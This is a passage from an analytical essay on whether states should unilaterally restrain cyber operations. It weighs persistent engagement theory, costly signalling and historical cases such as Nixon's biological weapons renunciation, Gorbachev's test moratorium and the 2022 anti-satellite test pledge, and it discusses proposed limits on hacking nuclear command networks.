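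Fischerkeller and Harknett had already answered part of this in 2019. They expected rivals' views of what is legitimate to overlap more through repeated contact, and did not assume that those views would match at the start. The prediction is reasonable, but it needs a time limit. If disagreement after eight years can still be treated as a sign of an immature competition, as it can after one year, no amount of disagreement can count against the theory.

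It is also unclear whether Americans would accept the rules they propose. Lin (2021), in *Responding to Fischerkeller on Initiative Persistence*, points out that the United States has not reconciled its approach with a willingness to accept similar Chinese efforts. Tacit bargaining is unlikely to produce shared limits if each side regards only its own operations as legitimate.

In October 2026 Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett defended their theory in *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder*. They welcome critique as a way to strengthen the theory, and note that it now informs many countries' national strategies and the work of agencies outside the military. This spread makes it more important to know whether the theory is right, but it doesn't show that it is, since governments can also adopt mistaken theories.

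### Balance or dominance

The danger of constant contest depends on whether the rivals are in a balanced competition or a competition for dominance. Healey and Snyder compare the balanced kind to lawful economic competition between democracies. Each state can reach its main goals without escalating, so it can limit its own conduct without any agreement with its rivals. Such unilateral restraint fits well with cyber persistence theory, which Healey and Snyder think leans towards balanced competition.

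In a competition for dominance, each side hopes eventually to impose its own rules, so losing does much more harm than in a balanced competition. Agreed rules would also be more useful, but harder to reach.

Such contests have ended in different ways. In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda in Sudan, and France backed down without a war. India and Pakistan kept their 1999 war at Kargil limited. But the crises among the European powers between 1905 and 1914 ended in a world war. Healey and Snyder observe that in most of these contests the limits came from each side's own calculations rather than explicit agreement on the rules. Such calculations can keep a conflict small for years and then change quickly.

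The background of Cyber Command's head may also matter. In 2020 Healey and Caudill worried that a later head might be a conventional war-fighter who would lose the subtlety of the strategy. By 2026 the post had gone to an officer from special operations, whereas earlier commanders had come from signals intelligence. Healey and Snyder expect this change to strengthen the tendency to seek dominance, because intelligence services are traditionally more watchful and wary. However, one officer's background is weak evidence, and civilian leaders set the goals.

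A rival that wants dominance may exploit restraint, so a state facing one loses more by refraining from everyday operations. But such a rival is also likely to react more strongly if it thinks it is about to lose, which makes the most threatening operations more dangerous.

### Whether forward operations have reduced attacks

Healey and Snyder think persistent engagement should by now have reduced the number or severity of attacks by other states. They see no obvious reduction after eight years, and say the consequences of cyber campaigns keep getting worse. Cyber Command's annual statements to Congress list dozens of activities but no case in which a rival backed down. The clearest fall in hostile activity that Healey and Snyder cite followed political pressure on China.

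The increase in attacks on the public record is a serious problem for the claim that the policy brings stability, but the policy may still have had an effect. If attacks would have doubled without it and rose by only half with it, the policy prevented many attacks and the record would still show an increase. Relations between the great powers also worsened over the same period, which would probably have led to more hacking with or without the policy. Some of the policy's successes may also be secret.

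The two sides also measure success differently. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, a National Interest article by the people who developed the theory, defines success as limiting a rival's gains or making one's own. By that standard, China could launch as many intrusions as before and still be losing if it stole less of value, which a count of attacks would not show. But Cyber Command also set a goal of improving the security and stability of cyberspace, and fewer stolen secrets would not by themselves make cyberspace more stable.

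A fall in attacks could also be misleading. Fischerkeller and Harknett expect rivals to pursue the same ends by other means if hacking becomes less effective. A country that suffers fewer intrusions but more bribery and physical sabotage may be no safer.

Healey asked in 2018 for clear criteria and deadlines, including signs that would show the policy was failing. Without them, the policy's supporters can take a fall in attacks as proof of success and a rise as proof that the military needs more freedom. Cyber Command could use its own records to compare hacking groups it disrupted with similar groups it left alone, and see how long the disrupted groups took to return. If Washington declared certain targets off-limits, analysts could check whether attacks on them fell more than attacks on other targets. Such a fall would provide evidence for tacit bargaining that a list of operations cannot.

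The operation against a Russian propaganda firm before the 2018 elections shows why such tests matter. It probably hindered one group for a short time, which is useful if the timing is right, but we can infer little from that about whether Russia interfered less in later elections.

Healey and Caudill thought in 2020 that the strategy needed sustained leadership, a trained force, clear signals to rivals, the trust of partners and good coordination between agencies. They saw perhaps only the leadership and the force in place, and five months after the force's 133 teams reached full capability, many no longer met training standards. A supporter could therefore blame poor results on poor execution, but a government deciding whether to hold back has to consider the policy it can carry out, with the signals and allies it has.

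The evidence does not establish that forward operations have reduced hostile activity overall, though they have plausibly stopped particular campaigns. The prediction that constant contest would lead rivals towards stable limits has much less support.

### Stuxnet as a precedent

Operations can also cause harms that appear years later. Healey has argued that Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, spurred Iran and other states to build up their cyber forces. If so, the attackers delayed Iran's nuclear program but helped to create a new cyber threat. Such harms would accumulate, just as the gains do in cyber persistence theory, and would count against those gains.

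The timing fits, since Iran's apparently retaliatory attacks on American banks and Saudi Aramco came soon after it identified the worm.

But this supports a narrower claim than Healey's, because an attack may affect whom a state retaliates against without being the reason it has hackers. Iran was already in a long conflict with the United States and Israel, and cyber forces were attractive to any government that could not match its enemies' aircraft. Cyber forces were also growing elsewhere, including in the United States, which had not suffered an attack like Stuxnet. Healey's claim is weaker still for Russia, whose hackers were already inside American networks in the late 1990s. Showing that Stuxnet made a difference would require knowing how fast Iran was expanding its cyber force before 2010 and how fast it would have expanded without the attack.

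A state planning a similar operation should still expect the target to learn from it, but it can't use Stuxnet to estimate how damaging that will be.

### Defence with limited operations

In a Cato Institute paper on cyber strategy, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen propose a middle course between constantly contesting rivals and abstaining completely. They would put most effort into defence and limit offensive operations, partly because their data showed that attacks seldom win concessions.

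Healey and Snyder similarly suggest that if states are in constant contact because their networks have no defensible borders, building fortifications is a more natural response than striking back. Harknett objects that good defences stop an intrusion but leave the attacker free to try again. That is true, but the attacker still has to spend more time and money on each success, and the defender avoids the risk of provoking a response.

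The disagreement is partly about the balance between forward operations and making networks more resilient, because persistent engagement includes both. Atkins suggests combining them by having forward operations give priority to collecting intelligence that helps defenders and to targeting the infrastructure hackers use. Police and economic agencies can sometimes act against that infrastructure without hacking, by asking or ordering server owners to remove malicious users.

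A state that follows this approach gives up less than the initiative argument implies. Suppose state A learns which servers its rival is using to rob A's companies. A can warn the companies, ask the countries hosting the servers to shut them down and, if that fails, disable the servers itself. It can do all this without hacking the rival's power grid or missile forces. A would give up much more by leaving those targets alone if hacking them were the only way to protect its companies.

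### How far the argument reaches

Fischerkeller and Harknett built their theory to explain competition below armed conflict. In a February 2019 essay, they distinguish that competition from armed conflict itself, where they think states should bargain over norms explicitly. Most of their examples involve theft, propaganda or sanctions. A state can accept their account of these operations and still refuse to disrupt a rival's nuclear command network.

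The boundary is less clear for quieter operations. The theory sorts operations mainly by their effects, and merely reading messages in a command network has no effect like that of an armed attack. Fischerkeller and Harknett wrote in 2019 that states had tacitly ruled out little besides operations with effects of that kind. Spying on nuclear networks, or leaving dormant code there, might therefore count as ordinary competition. Yet such an intrusion is dangerous even if it has had no effects so far, because the rival may fear what will happen next. The destruction of Iranian centrifuges is also hard to classify, since Perkovich includes it among examples of everyday faits accomplis although it caused physical damage.

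The two authors do say that dominant states must identify operations that could inadvertently lead to war. A rule against disrupting nuclear command networks would be one way to do that, and it would fit their theory better than treating all networks alike in operations below the threshold of armed attack.

Tacit bargaining also works better when mistakes can be corrected. If a state goes too far and its rival expels diplomats or takes a few websites offline, it can adjust and try again. It can't safely find the limit for nuclear networks this way, because a single mistake might be catastrophic. Healey and Caudill suspect that persistent engagement may work only when a state uses it sparingly in relatively peaceful times, and may provoke a harsher reaction during a major crisis.

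Risks accumulate as well as gains. If each intrusion into a nuclear network carried an independent 0.2% risk of grave escalation, 100 of them would carry a combined risk of about 18%. Stolen designs may justify hundreds of small operations over a decade, but it is hard to see what cumulative gain from repeatedly disrupting a command network would offset a risk of that size.

The point about lost access does apply to A's crisis. It gives A a reason to stay in the rival's network and watch, but not to disrupt it. A has to weigh that reason against the risk of being discovered.

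## Whether rivals follow when one state holds back first

The argument for unilateral restraint holds even if the rival never reciprocates, but it would be stronger if the rival did. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, holding back once would be worthwhile if it had more than a one in three chance of leading the rival to give up an operation. Scholars have developed methods for raising that chance, and governments have occasionally tried something similar.

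### An arms race in reverse

In the early 1960s Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. An arms race continues because each side responds to the other's moves, and Osgood thought the two sides could respond to each other's restraint in the same way. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a meeting at Harvard that the arms build-up offered some hope because the great powers were "geared toward response".

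A state using GRIT announces a limited concession and a date for it, and invites its rival to choose a concession in return. It then carries out the concession on time, in a way the rival can check, even if the rival has promised nothing. If the rival reciprocates, the state takes a somewhat bigger step. If not, it continues with small steps for a while, since the rival may suspect a trick and need time to change its mind. According to an essay from Harvard's Belfer Center, each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state's security. The state also keeps the means to retaliate if the rival takes advantage.

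GRIT gives a suspicious rival more time to reciprocate than tit-for-tat, in which a state retaliates at once. But only GRIT's early steps count as unilateral restraint, because the size of the later ones depends on how the rival responds.

The usual example is from June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and Bidgood (2021), in *Just GRIT and Bear It*, counts both Kennedy and George H. W. Bush among the presidents who used the approach. But Kennedy's promise was conditional, and the three countries had already been negotiating a test ban for years. The speech may have sped up an agreement they all wanted.

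### What makes a gesture believable

A state planning a surprise attack wants to look peaceful, so its rival has reason to doubt any friendly gesture. A costly signal is an action that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied this idea to trust, arguing that a gesture reassures a rival if a state with limited aims would risk it but a state hoping to exploit the rival would not.

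Suppose state A can give up a tool for disrupting its rival's air defences. The tool is worth 3 to A if A is peaceful, because it hardly expects to use it, and 15 if A is planning a war. If the rival's trust is worth 10 to A in either case, only a peaceful A will give up the tool, so the rival can infer that A is peaceful when it does. If the tool is worth only 3 to a warlike A as well, A will give it up whatever its plans, and the rival can't infer anything about those plans.

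James Fearon, whose work on signals mostly concerns threats, distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. A state can tie its hands, so that it will incur costs later if it breaks its word, or it can sink costs by incurring them now with no way to recover them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds instalment costs, which the state will incur in the future whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can recover by keeping its word. All four mechanisms can also support a promise of restraint.

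| Type of cost | When A pays | Cyber example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A's president publicly rules out disrupting nuclear command networks and will lose face if anyone catches A doing so |
| Sunk | Now, with no way to recover it | A tells software makers about flaws that its hackers were saving for a war |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | A commits itself to ten years of funding for an outside office that reviews its operations |
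| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | A retrains an attack team to protect hospitals, which pays off only if the team stays there |

Real signals usually mix several types. A later government could cut the review office's budget, so the promise to fund it may itself need a guarantee.

Quek tested the four types of cost on 1,707 American adults. They read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that sending the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the first country was to carry out the threat. A high cost made the threat more believable for all four types, but a low cost did so only if it was reducible. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that both of Fearon's types also influenced members of the Israeli parliament.

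If people judge promises of restraint the way they judged threats in Quek's experiment, a single small concession might achieve nothing. That would be a problem for Osgood's GRIT strategy, which starts with small steps. But the experiment tested one threat at a time, whereas Osgood expected a series of steps to have an effect, so the result doesn't refute him.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the four types to promises about how a state would use future AI, and some of their doubts also apply to hacking. A state that intends to strike later may gain more from its rival's trust than a peaceful state does. If A is warlike and values that trust at 20, it will give up a tool worth 15 to gain it, so giving up the tool does not show that A is peaceful. Sunk and instalment costs are especially weak signals here, because A bears them whether or not it later attacks.

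A state can tie its hands by staking its reputation on a promise, but this can fail in cyberspace because its rival may not catch it breaking the promise. Suppose state A would lose 50 in reputation if caught, but has only a one in five chance of being caught. The expected penalty is 10, which won't stop A from carrying out an operation worth 15. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, although they cite a survey experiment suggesting that such penalties can make assurances credible.

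A state's intentions can change with its leaders. President Obama's strict approval rules for cyber operations lasted less than six years before President Trump loosened them. A rival that trusted the rules in 2012 would have judged Obama's intentions correctly but misjudged how long the United States would keep the rules.

### Restraint that nobody can see

Rivals can't see a cyber operation that a state decided against. They will notice if it stops setting off nuclear explosions or hitting satellites with missiles, because the explosions shake the ground and the hits leave debris that radars can track.

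Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that state A is inside its command network, and its engineers would find an intruder 30% of the time. If they search and find nothing, the rival should still put the chance at 41%, even if A left a year ago. A search that found 95% of intruders would lower the figure to about 5%, but few states can be that confident in their searches.

The rival might also mistake a third country's software, or spying that A never promised to stop, for a breach of A's promise, and A could quickly lose the credit it had earned by keeping its word for years.

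Published rules help a little. Allies, legislators and A's own officials can hold the government to them, and the rival knows which operations it can complain about. A rule against altering data in missile-warning systems is much easier to apply than one against "irresponsible" operations, which is useless for this purpose because every government thinks its own operations are responsible.

A can also show how it makes decisions without revealing the decisions. Christopher Park suggests this for biological research in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. A state that does not want to describe its work on defences against germs can still explain who reviews that work and how they keep it from becoming a weapons programme. In the same way, A could publish who must approve an operation against a nuclear-armed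 state and have a legislative committee confirm each year that officials had followed the procedure. This would probably reassure A's allies more than its rival, which has no reason to trust A's legislators. Obama's directive was secret when he issued it, so it did even less to reassure other states.

Park also suggests that states share their military doctrine and training, since an army can hardly use a weapon on a large scale without practising. This would be less informative for hacking, because attack teams are small and much of their training is the same as a spy's.

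Of the three measures, disclosing a vulnerability gives the rival the most to check. Its engineers can confirm that the flaw exists and then repair it, after which A can't use it even if A's government changes. This is close to the kind of step Osgood had in mind. But criminals may exploit the flaw before everyone has repaired it, and the rival doesn't know how many other flaws A has kept. The United States published its procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose in 2017, but most individual decisions remain secret.

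### Two first steps that Moscow and Washington did not match

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. He limited further work to defence and ordered the Pentagon to recommend how to dispose of its stocks. Bidgood and Revill describe how his science advisers had found the weapons slow, unreliable, unpredictable and of little use on a battlefield. The United States had a limited stock of them and a large nuclear arsenal. It kept its chemical weapons, which officials thought more useful for deterrence. Yet after trials on land and at sea, the army believed it could carry out a large-scale biological attack.

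The Soviet Union publicly followed the United States. It dropped its demand for a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, and in August 1971 the two governments put forward identical drafts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention. But after signing the treaty in 1972, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme in secret. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged it in 1992.

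The Americans had tried hard to make their compliance visible. They began destroying their stocks in July 1971 with wide press coverage, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to a converted site. None of this could prove that there was no other laboratory elsewhere. The Russian scholar Sergey Rogov later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the assurances whatever the United States had done to prove them.

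Nixon's renunciation was probably worthwhile anyway. American nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, so keeping biological weapons would have added little protection against the Soviet ones. The CIA had also warned in 1964 that many less developed countries could acquire biological or chemical weapons without much difficulty, which gave the United States a reason to discourage interest in them. Nixon's decision may have tempted Moscow to seek a lead, which would count against it, but the Soviet programme was already decades old.

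In 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year and offered to extend the moratorium if the United States stopped too. The United States did not stop, but he extended the moratorium several times anyway. The Soviet Union went 19 months without a test, during which the United States conducted more than 20.

American officials refused for several reasons. They remembered that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had stopped testing in 1958 and then abruptly resumed three years later. The United States was still modernising its nuclear forces, whereas the Soviet Union had largely finished. Some officials also believed that the Soviet Union had carried out an unusual number of tests just before stopping. President Reagan told reporters that the Russians had no more tests to do. He also wanted to protect his missile defence programme,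 because limits on testing might have slowed it.

Gorbachev's announcement didn't help. He informed Reagan only a day before telling the world, and the White House took this as a sign that he expected publicity rather than an agreement. It quickly invited Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, partly to make its own announcement first. The Soviet news agency called the invitation a distraction.

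The United States did not join Gorbachev's moratorium, but the dispute revived talks on how to verify limits on testing. In 1988 experts from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 two treaties signed in the 1970s came into force. Alan Collins, a scholar quoted by Bidgood and Revill, thinks that Gorbachev's persistence began to reduce Western suspicion. This is roughly what Osgood would have predicted. But Gorbachev was also making other concessions and meeting Reagan in person, so it is hard to separate the effect of the moratorium. The moratorium seems to have been a small sacrifice for the Soviet Union because its weapons programmes had slowed, so even a modest diplomatic gain made it worthwhile.

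### A response within eight days

The best example supporting the optional premise is from 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. Bush was ready to do this even if Moscow did nothing. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar measures, promising to eliminate nuclear artillery shells and mines, remove tactical weapons from ships and take 503 long-range missiles off alert. Bush and Yeltsin, who succeeded Gorbachev in Moscow, each added more measures in January 1992.

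Bush handled his announcement more carefully than Gorbachev had handled his in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev that morning, and Bush telephoned him before going on television. But the circumstances were also far better. The Cold War was ending, the two governments had cooperated against Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait, and neither was carrying out a large nuclear build-up. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made Bush worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. Both governments were short of money, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles.

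Much of what Bush gave up was unpopular at home. The US Navy already wanted to get rid of its nuclear cruise missiles, and Bush's national security adviser called one of the cancelled weapons "a terrible program". Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, was less enthusiastic, because his staff thought short-range weapons stationed abroad reassured allies. The cuts would probably have been worth making even if the Soviet Union had not reciprocated, but reciprocation mattered a great deal to Bush, who wanted Soviet warheads in safe storage before the country broke up.

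The two countries never turned the cuts into a treaty, and there are still no binding limits on short-range nuclear weapons. Moscow did not adopt everything Bush had proposed. Outsiders also find it much harder to count warheads in a bunker than to detect a nuclear test.

Gorbachev's response included another one-year halt to nuclear testing, which Yeltsin extended. This time Congress reacted, and in October 1992 Bush signed a law suspending American tests, a halt Moscow had sought from his predecessor in 1985. Bidgood and Revill report that the United States has kept to the moratorium ever since.

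### Missiles against satellites

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth to hit satellites. No treaty forbids such tests, as the Carnegie Endowment noted at the time. The promise followed a Russian test in November 2021 that created more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and sent seven people on the International Space Station to shelter in their capsules. Such debris can stay in orbit for decades. A Chinese test in 2007 produced over 3,500 pieces, and more than 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

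The United States gave up very little by making the pledge. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) describes it as confirming an implicit policy in place since 2008, the year of the last American test. The pledge doesn't forbid the missiles themselves or other weapons against satellites. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary acknowledged that the United States has weapons in orbit, according to CNA's *US orbital weapons acknowledgement a "landmark" move, US Space Command official says* (2026).

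Many states followed, but none of them gave up a weapon it had demonstrated. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly supported a halt to these tests by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions, and 37 other countries have made the same pledge. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever shown that they can destroy a satellite this way. Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained, according to SpaceNews (2023). The countries that joined did help to establish a norm, which may one day make a test more embarrassing.

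The United States was still keeping its pledge in October 2026, when the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* examined the pledge's legal status. Any president can drop it, however. Two resolutions supporting the UN vote lapsed in Congress, and a search found no later bill to make the pledge binding. In July 2026 American diplomats gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, but the pledge was not among them. In 1985, by contrast, Congress passed a law barring American tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from them.

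Russia's 2021 test appears to be the most recent by any country, but Russia and China may have had no need for another. The pledge makes sense for the United States even if Russia or China tests again, because debris from any country's test endangers American satellites, and another American test would add to the danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that these tests achieve little militarily. A Pentagon planner could reply that a weapon is hard to rely on if nobody may test it against a real target, though the United States had already gone 14 years without such a test when it made the pledge.

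### Trade secrets and pressure

Only one of the five cases is about hacking, and it began with pressure rather than a concession. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. China had been doing this on a large scale. The United States said it never had, so it gave up little or nothing by agreeing.

By the time Obama and Xi reached their understanding, the United States had been pressing China for two years, including by indicting Chinese officers and threatening sanctions. Healey and Snyder cite two senior American officials who dealt with the problem, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, and the security company FireEye as sources for the steep drop in Chinese hacking that followed. The decline seems to have started in 2014, before the understanding, which suggests that the pressure mattered more than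 the agreement itself. Changes inside China may also have contributed, since Xi was then fighting corruption and reorganising the armed forces.

Outsiders could observe the drop because there were so many victims. If investigators discover 30% of break-ins, they will see a fall from 100 to 10 as a fall from about 30 to 3. They can't learn much this way about a single nuclear command network. Even with many victims, an observed drop may only mean that the hackers have become better at hiding.

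The drop did not settle the matter, and the United States renewed its threats in 2018. In September 2026 Healey and Snyder still counted stealing technology among Xi's goals, so they evidently don't think the promise restrains him. Compliance probably can't be measured exactly, because the understanding did not cover spying for national security, and a stolen jet engine design can help both an air force and an airline.

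The agreement was still worthwhile for the United States, because it gained some years of reduced theft for a promise that required it to give up almost nothing. But the case is not evidence that China would have stopped if the United States had merely set an example.

### Comparing the cases

| First step | What the initiator gave up | Could others check it? | Did the main rival follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
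| Biological weapons, 1969 | Weapons that its advisers thought of little use | Only at known sites | In public, but not in secret |
| Nuclear tests, 1985 | 19 months of testing, after its main programmes had slowed | Largely | No, though talks revived |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Many weapons, some of them already unwanted | Partly | Yes, within eight days |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | A kind of test it had not run since 2008 | Yes | No |
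| Commercial theft, 2015 | Little or nothing on the American side | Partly | China cut back for a time, under pressure |

The initiators generally gave up things they could easily do without. This is sensible, since a state should be quickest to renounce an operation that brings it little. But the gestures were weak signals, because an aggressive government might have made them too. The cases therefore don't show how A's rival would respond if A gave up something valuable, such as its only way into a military network.

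Visibility mattered less than GRIT would suggest. The halts to nuclear and anti-satellite tests were easy to check, but the main rivals did not join either of them at the time. The cuts of 1991 were harder to check, but rivals matched many of them almost at once. In 1991, unlike in the earlier cases, both governments already wanted fewer of the weapons involved and had begun to trust each other. Bidgood and Revill conclude that a rival needs some trust already in place to read such a signal correctly, and that initiatives may work better once arms programmes have levelled off. Cyber forces are still growing, and the governments that have them trust each other very little.

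Who proposes a measure can also count against it. In another annex to the study, the China specialist Tong Zhao argues that Moscow and Beijing may oppose a sensible measure simply because it comes from Washington. Zhao suggests letting countries outside the main rivalry lead and take the credit. A norm against hacking nuclear networks might have a better chance if Brazil or Indonesia proposed it, although those countries would have no such operations to give up.

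Five famous cases are also a poor guide to how often rivals follow. Suppose governments took 50 such steps and rivals matched five. If historians wrote about all five successes but only five of the 45 failures, half of the known cases would be successes, although the true rate was one in ten. One less famous attempt was Russia's promise in 2019 not to deploy medium-range missiles until the United States did. The US government, which accused Russia of having already broken the treaty on such missiles, showed no interest in discussing the offer until 2022, and Russia withdrew it in August 2025.

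Some successes may also be missing from the record. If one state quietly dropped a plan to hack a rival's warning satellites and the rival dropped a similar plan, neither would have told anybody. India and Pakistan have each kept a moratorium on nuclear tests since 1998, through repeated crises and without a treaty. Rabia Akhtar, who discusses the two countries in the same study, thinks such steps are useful even if they don't lead to an agreement, mainly because they give states more time and make each side a little more predictable.

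The timing of past responses is discouraging for A's crisis. The Biological Weapons Convention took more than two years to follow Nixon's announcement, and the test treaties came into force five years after Gorbachev's. Gorbachev answered Bush in eight days, but Bush could telephone him and say exactly what the United States was giving up. A's rival doesn't know that A is in its network, so it won't notice if A leaves.

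## Which targets a unilateral rule should protect

Because A's rival may never notice A's restraint, A needs rules worth keeping even if nobody responds to them. The rules need to specify which networks to leave alone, what the exceptions are and who can grant one, because an officer with forty possible targets can't apply a rule like "avoid dangerous operations".

### Nuclear command networks

Acton's 2020 proposal for unilateral restraint is mostly a procedure. He wants governments to be cautious about approving operations that might cause escalation, especially those aimed at nuclear forces or their supporting networks, including networks shared with conventional forces. Analysts who study the foreign government's leaders would help planners assess an operation's risks, because planners' training rarely covers how a frightened government might react. In the United States, a civilian official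 confirmed by the Senate would normally make any decision not reserved for the president. Planners would have to present at least two options, including one that left nuclear systems alone.

The requirement for a second option is useful because the argument for restraint depends partly on whether a safer means exists, and a planner who has spent a year getting into a network has little reason to look for one. In A's crisis, the alternative might be to jam the radios of the rival's tank divisions. A leader who sees both plans can ask what the intrusion would add.

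Acton acknowledges that this would be hard to do well. Somebody has to decide which operations are "potentially escalatory", and an official who labels a proposal as routine can keep it from reaching the president. Officials also tend to give unlikely disasters too little weight when they expect a benefit soon. And because the procedure doesn't forbid any operation, a reckless president could be well briefed and still approve every proposal.

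A stricter rule would put some networks off limits altogether. Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021), in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, explored a commitment by Washington and Beijing not to break into the core of each other's nuclear command systems, even to spy. The study came out of a three-year dialogue between the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. It suggests several ways to define the core:

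- Both governments agree on a general description, which might cover command posts, warning satellites and radars, the weapons, the links between them and their power supplies.
- Each government tells the other which parts of its own system to avoid.
- Neither describes its system. A government that finds an intruder in a core network tells the suspected culprit, which then withdraws or explains itself.

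Any of these commitments could apply in peacetime only.

State A could adopt the second approach alone by promising to stay out of whatever its rival lists. The rival might then list all its military networks, so A would have to limit the promise to systems with a particular function, such as sending launch orders. The rival might also refuse to give A a list of its most important systems. The third approach avoids both problems, but it starts to work only after the rival has found an intruder, which is when the danger begins.

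The Chinese participants generally welcomed such limits. They thought the United States was able and willing to attack China's command systems in a war, and doubted that China could do the same. Most American experts considered the limits inadvisable or impractical. They assumed that China would start any conflict and doubted that it would keep a promise. They also wanted to keep the means to interfere with Chinese missiles.

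Doubts about whether China would keep its word are a good reason to reject a bargain, but not to reject a rule that benefits the United States even if China doesn't reciprocate. In the two-state model, an operation with a benefit of 15 and a possible loss of 10,000 isn't worthwhile if it raises the probability of that loss by more than 0.15 percentage points, whatever the rival does. A better objection is that the United States may want to interfere with China's missiles, since an attack that protected American bases could be worth far more than 15. But according to Perkovich and colleagues, China may use one command system for its conventional and nuclear missiles. If so, the attacks with the largest benefit are also among the most likely to make China fear for its nuclear deterrent.

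The study also found that Chinese officials think trust has to come before concrete steps, while American officials think concrete steps, often of self-restraint, are the main way to build it. If the American officials are right, one government has to take such a step before the other does.

In Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, Perkovich and Levite write that either country can tighten its own controls without waiting for the other. They want leaders to assume that the rival will eventually discover any sensitive operation, and they want independent "red teams" to look for flaws in each one as an opponent would.

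Suppose A's planners think the rival has a 10% chance of finding an intrusion, and that discovery would add a 1% chance of grave escalation. The overall risk of escalation is 0.1%, so an operation worth 15 looks acceptable. If A assumes discovery is certain, the risk is 1% and the operation is clearly a bad idea. This assumption is too pessimistic for an intrusion that lasts only a few days, but it corrects for the optimism of planners who want approval.

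### A no-first-use pledge for cyberattacks

The United States has never made a no-first-use pledge for nuclear weapons. The Obama administration reportedly considered the idea twice and rejected it, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021). Joe Biden favoured a similar policy as a candidate, but his administration's 2022 review kept the option of first use.

Schneider (2020), in *A Strategic Cyber No-First-Use Policy?*, proposed a no-first-use pledge for the most serious cyberattacks. In *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, a set of slides from the same year, she argues that American strategy needs two thresholds. Below the lower one, the United States can disrupt foreign hackers without provoking violence. The upper one should deter other states from attacks with violent effects on American citizens, infrastructure or nuclear capabilities. But the United States can hardly call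 such attacks unacceptable if it might carry them out first. Schneider calls this the "hypocrisy problem" and offers the pledge as a solution.

For nuclear forces, the pledge covers only cyberattacks that directly impede a state's ability to launch or recall them. It leaves out attacks on intelligence, surveillance and warning systems. Schneider accepts that these may also be dangerous, but they are harder to distinguish from attacks on conventional forces, which often use the same systems. A broader pledge would rule out many ordinary wartime targets, and a state probably shouldn't make a pledge it couldn't keep during a war.

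However, the narrow version doesn't cover attacks that corrupt data, which Schneider now considers the greatest danger. A state could close this gap by defining the forbidden act instead of the forbidden system. It could promise never to alter or invent data in a missile-warning system, whatever else the system does. It would give up little, since it can usually fight a conventional battle without faking a missile warning.

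The pledge also allows a state to plant dormant code in a rival's launch system, since that is not yet an attack.

Schneider asks whether the objections to a nuclear pledge also apply to a cyber one, and they mostly don't. The National Interest (2019) argued that without the risk of an American nuclear strike, rivals would test how much they could get away with. A cyber pledge gives up only one kind of response, so the United States could still answer with sanctions or missiles. Schneider's slides combine the pledge with stronger defences and punishment by other means.

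Under George W. Bush and Obama, the strongest argument against a no-first-use pledge was the need to deter chemical and especially biological attacks, according to *It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy*. Secret malware would seem to add little to that deterrent. During much of the Cold War, the United States also expected to need nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. It doesn't depend on cyberattacks in the same way, though a state with a weak air force and good hackers might.

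A nuclear missile in a submarine still works after the enemy has struck first, but malware works best as a surprise. So a state that promises not to use malware first may be giving up its best chance to use it at all. That is a real disadvantage, but the pledge covers only attacks that a state should very rarely want to make.

### Why nuclear networks need more than deterrence

A no-first-use pledge lets a state retaliate in kind. For nuclear networks, that may be a mistake.

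Matteucci (2021), in *Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict*, argues that threats are a poor defence against quiet attacks on American nuclear networks. Rivals won't believe the United States would start a war over a hidden intrusion, and milder punishments may not deter them. Retaliating against their nuclear networks could be dangerously destabilising. The United States may also fail to detect the attack or identify the attacker. A clear threat would have to reveal highly classified information about which systems matter, while a vague one could be misunderstood.

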